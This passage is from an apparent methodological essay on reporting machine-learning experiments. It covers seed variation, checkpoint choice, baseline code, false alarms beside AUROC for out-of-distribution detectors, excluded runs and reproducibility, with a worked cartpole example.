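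Li and colleagues also compared fixed copies of the full and basic versions on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The interval for the difference was −0.404 to −0.020 points, much narrower than the interval over seeds. It describes how the difference between those two trained networks might change with new photographs. Li and colleagues explain that it does not cover retraining, which readers could not tell from the numbers alone.

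### Checkpoints, settings and baseline code

The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking. On the same ImageNet photographs, the basic version's accuracy was 82.28% at its best checkpoint and 80.90% at its last, while the full version's was 82.12% and 81.95%. The basic version leads by 0.16 points at the best checkpoints, but the full version leads by 1.05 points at the last. Li and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on the same images they used for the reported results. They disclose this and print both sets of scores.

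Garg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each language model and dataset, chose among them on validation data, and used the official test set only for the final evaluation. An OOD study should also state whether any altered episodes influenced the choice of settings, because a detector tuned on episodes with doubled gravity has an advantage when the test also doubles gravity. Krishnamachari adds that researchers should describe their tuning procedure and apply it to the baselines as well as to their own method.

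The measured improvement can also depend on which code produced the baseline. Li and colleagues ran an older classifier in its original code, then in their own modified code with the new components switched off. On a dataset of car photographs, the original code scored 83.08% and the modified code 81.70%. With the new components switched on, the modified code scored 83.71%, which is 0.6 percentage points above the first baseline and 2.0 above the second.

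### False alarms beside AUROC

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the kernel-density detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on a stuck engine and PEDM had 0.927 on a change in the physics. These scores are almost equal, but the detectors' alarms were very different.

| Detector and fault | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean delay (maximum 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, stuck engine | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| PEDM, changed physics | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |

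At the FPR95 threshold, the kernel-density detector would wrongly flag half of the normal steps, and PEDM would wrongly flag far fewer. But Mittag and colleagues measured the delay using each detector's own alarm threshold, and PEDM's alarm came more than 250 steps later.

The number of false alarms can also vary between seeds when AUROC barely changes. In one *TRACE* test, AUROC had a mean of 0.984 and an SD of 0.001 over three seeds, while the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold had a mean of 0.061 and an SD of 0.028. The test contained 467 safe texts, and the main results give a false-alarm rate of 0.088 for one seed. The only counts that fit all these figures are 41, 29 and 15 false alarms, a difference an operator would notice. If the paper had included these counts, readers would not have to calculate them.

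### Failed and excluded runs

Krishnamachari recommends writing the exclusion rule before the experiment, reporting how many runs it removed, and showing the results with and without those runs if the exclusions matter. He also notes that a crash may be a result. If 2 runs out of 30 crash, the report should include the 7% crash rate.

In a detection study, a policy may never learn its task, such as balancing a pole. Researchers can exclude it under a rule based on reward if they set the rule in advance and limit their claim to policies that reach the required reward. Excluding a policy because the detector scored badly on it would hide the detector failures that readers need to know about.

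### Objections to the standard

The computing time needed is a serious objection to requiring many trials. One ImageNet training run of the basic classifier took Li and colleagues about 210 hours of graphics-processor time, so ten seeds would occupy their three processors for about 29 days. Their compromise was reasonable: they used single runs for their main ImageNet results, repeated seeds on smaller datasets, and stated which results came from single runs. Limited computing time can justify training only one policy, but the report should still state how many policies were trained. Listing five scores takes only one row of an appendix.

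Another objection, which is partly right, is that an interval from three seeds makes weak data look more rigorous than they are. If the scores are normally distributed, the SD of three scores is less than a third of the true SD about one time in ten. The t interval allows for this on average, but it can still be badly wrong if one policy in twenty fails and none of the three sampled does.

With three trials, researchers should report the three scores first, then the interval and the assumption behind it, and avoid ranking detectors unless the gap is very large. If they leave out the interval and report only the means, readers might trust those means even more. For a single detector, the three scores alone may be enough.

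### The pole-length result as a model report

The following version of the 2021 cartpole result uses the published scores. Square brackets mark information that the paper does not state or that the researchers would need to add from their code and records.

A report should give each trial's score, the uncertainty in the results and the details of the experiment. For example, an ensemble and Monte Carlo DropConnect each had five trials at detecting a pole of length 2 (default 0.5), which the test set includes because the agents failed at it. In trial order, the ensemble's AUROCs were 0.862, 0.826, 0.993, 0.864 and 0.870, with a mean of 0.883 (95% t interval 0.80 to 0.96). DropConnect's were 0.888, 0.987, 0.822, 0.936 and 0.765, with a mean of 0.880 (0.77 to 0.99). The ensemble's mean is 0.003 higher (95% Welch interval −0.111 to 0.118). The comparison is unpaired because the detectors use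 different networks, and all intervals assume independent, roughly normal scores. These trials do not show which detector is better, or that the two are equally good. A full report would also define failure, say what each trial repeated and held fixed, and give the numbers of policies, detector fits and test episodes per detector, none of which are stated. It would add FPR95 from the saved scores and, from the records, how the researchers chose settings and checkpoints, how many runs they excluded and why, and the software and hardware they used.

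The missing replication details matter most because readers need them to tell whether the intervals apply to the two methods or only to one trained system of each kind.

### Repeating a computation and testing a finding

Krishnamachari calls a paper reproducible if an independent reader can rerun the experiment and "get the same numbers". Releasing the code and seeds makes this possible, apart from small differences between computers. It also lets others find mistakes, as in the audit of UB-GOLD, where reading the code showed that the number after the ± was a variance.

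Getting the same numbers by rerunning the code with the same seeds confirms that the researchers reported their computation correctly. It adds no independent trials, so it does not show that the finding holds for new seeds. Suppose two detectors are equally good, but detector A happens to win on all five policies trained with seeds 0 to 4. Anyone who reruns the code with those seeds should see the same five wins. With seeds 5 to 9, the chance that A wins all five again is only 1 in 32.

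The published seeds may also be the ones that scored best. If a team ran 20 seeds and released only the best five, the average of those five would typically be about 1.2 SDs above the true mean, even though anyone could reproduce it exactly. Researchers should therefore state how they chose the seeds and how many others they ran.

A new seed tests whether a finding holds under other conditions only if it changes those conditions. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, for example, a new seed leaves the saved policy unchanged, so it can't show whether the ranking holds for other policies. Even with new policies, the result would apply to only one version of the code. A team that writes its own version from the paper's description can find out whether the result depends on details that the paper left out.
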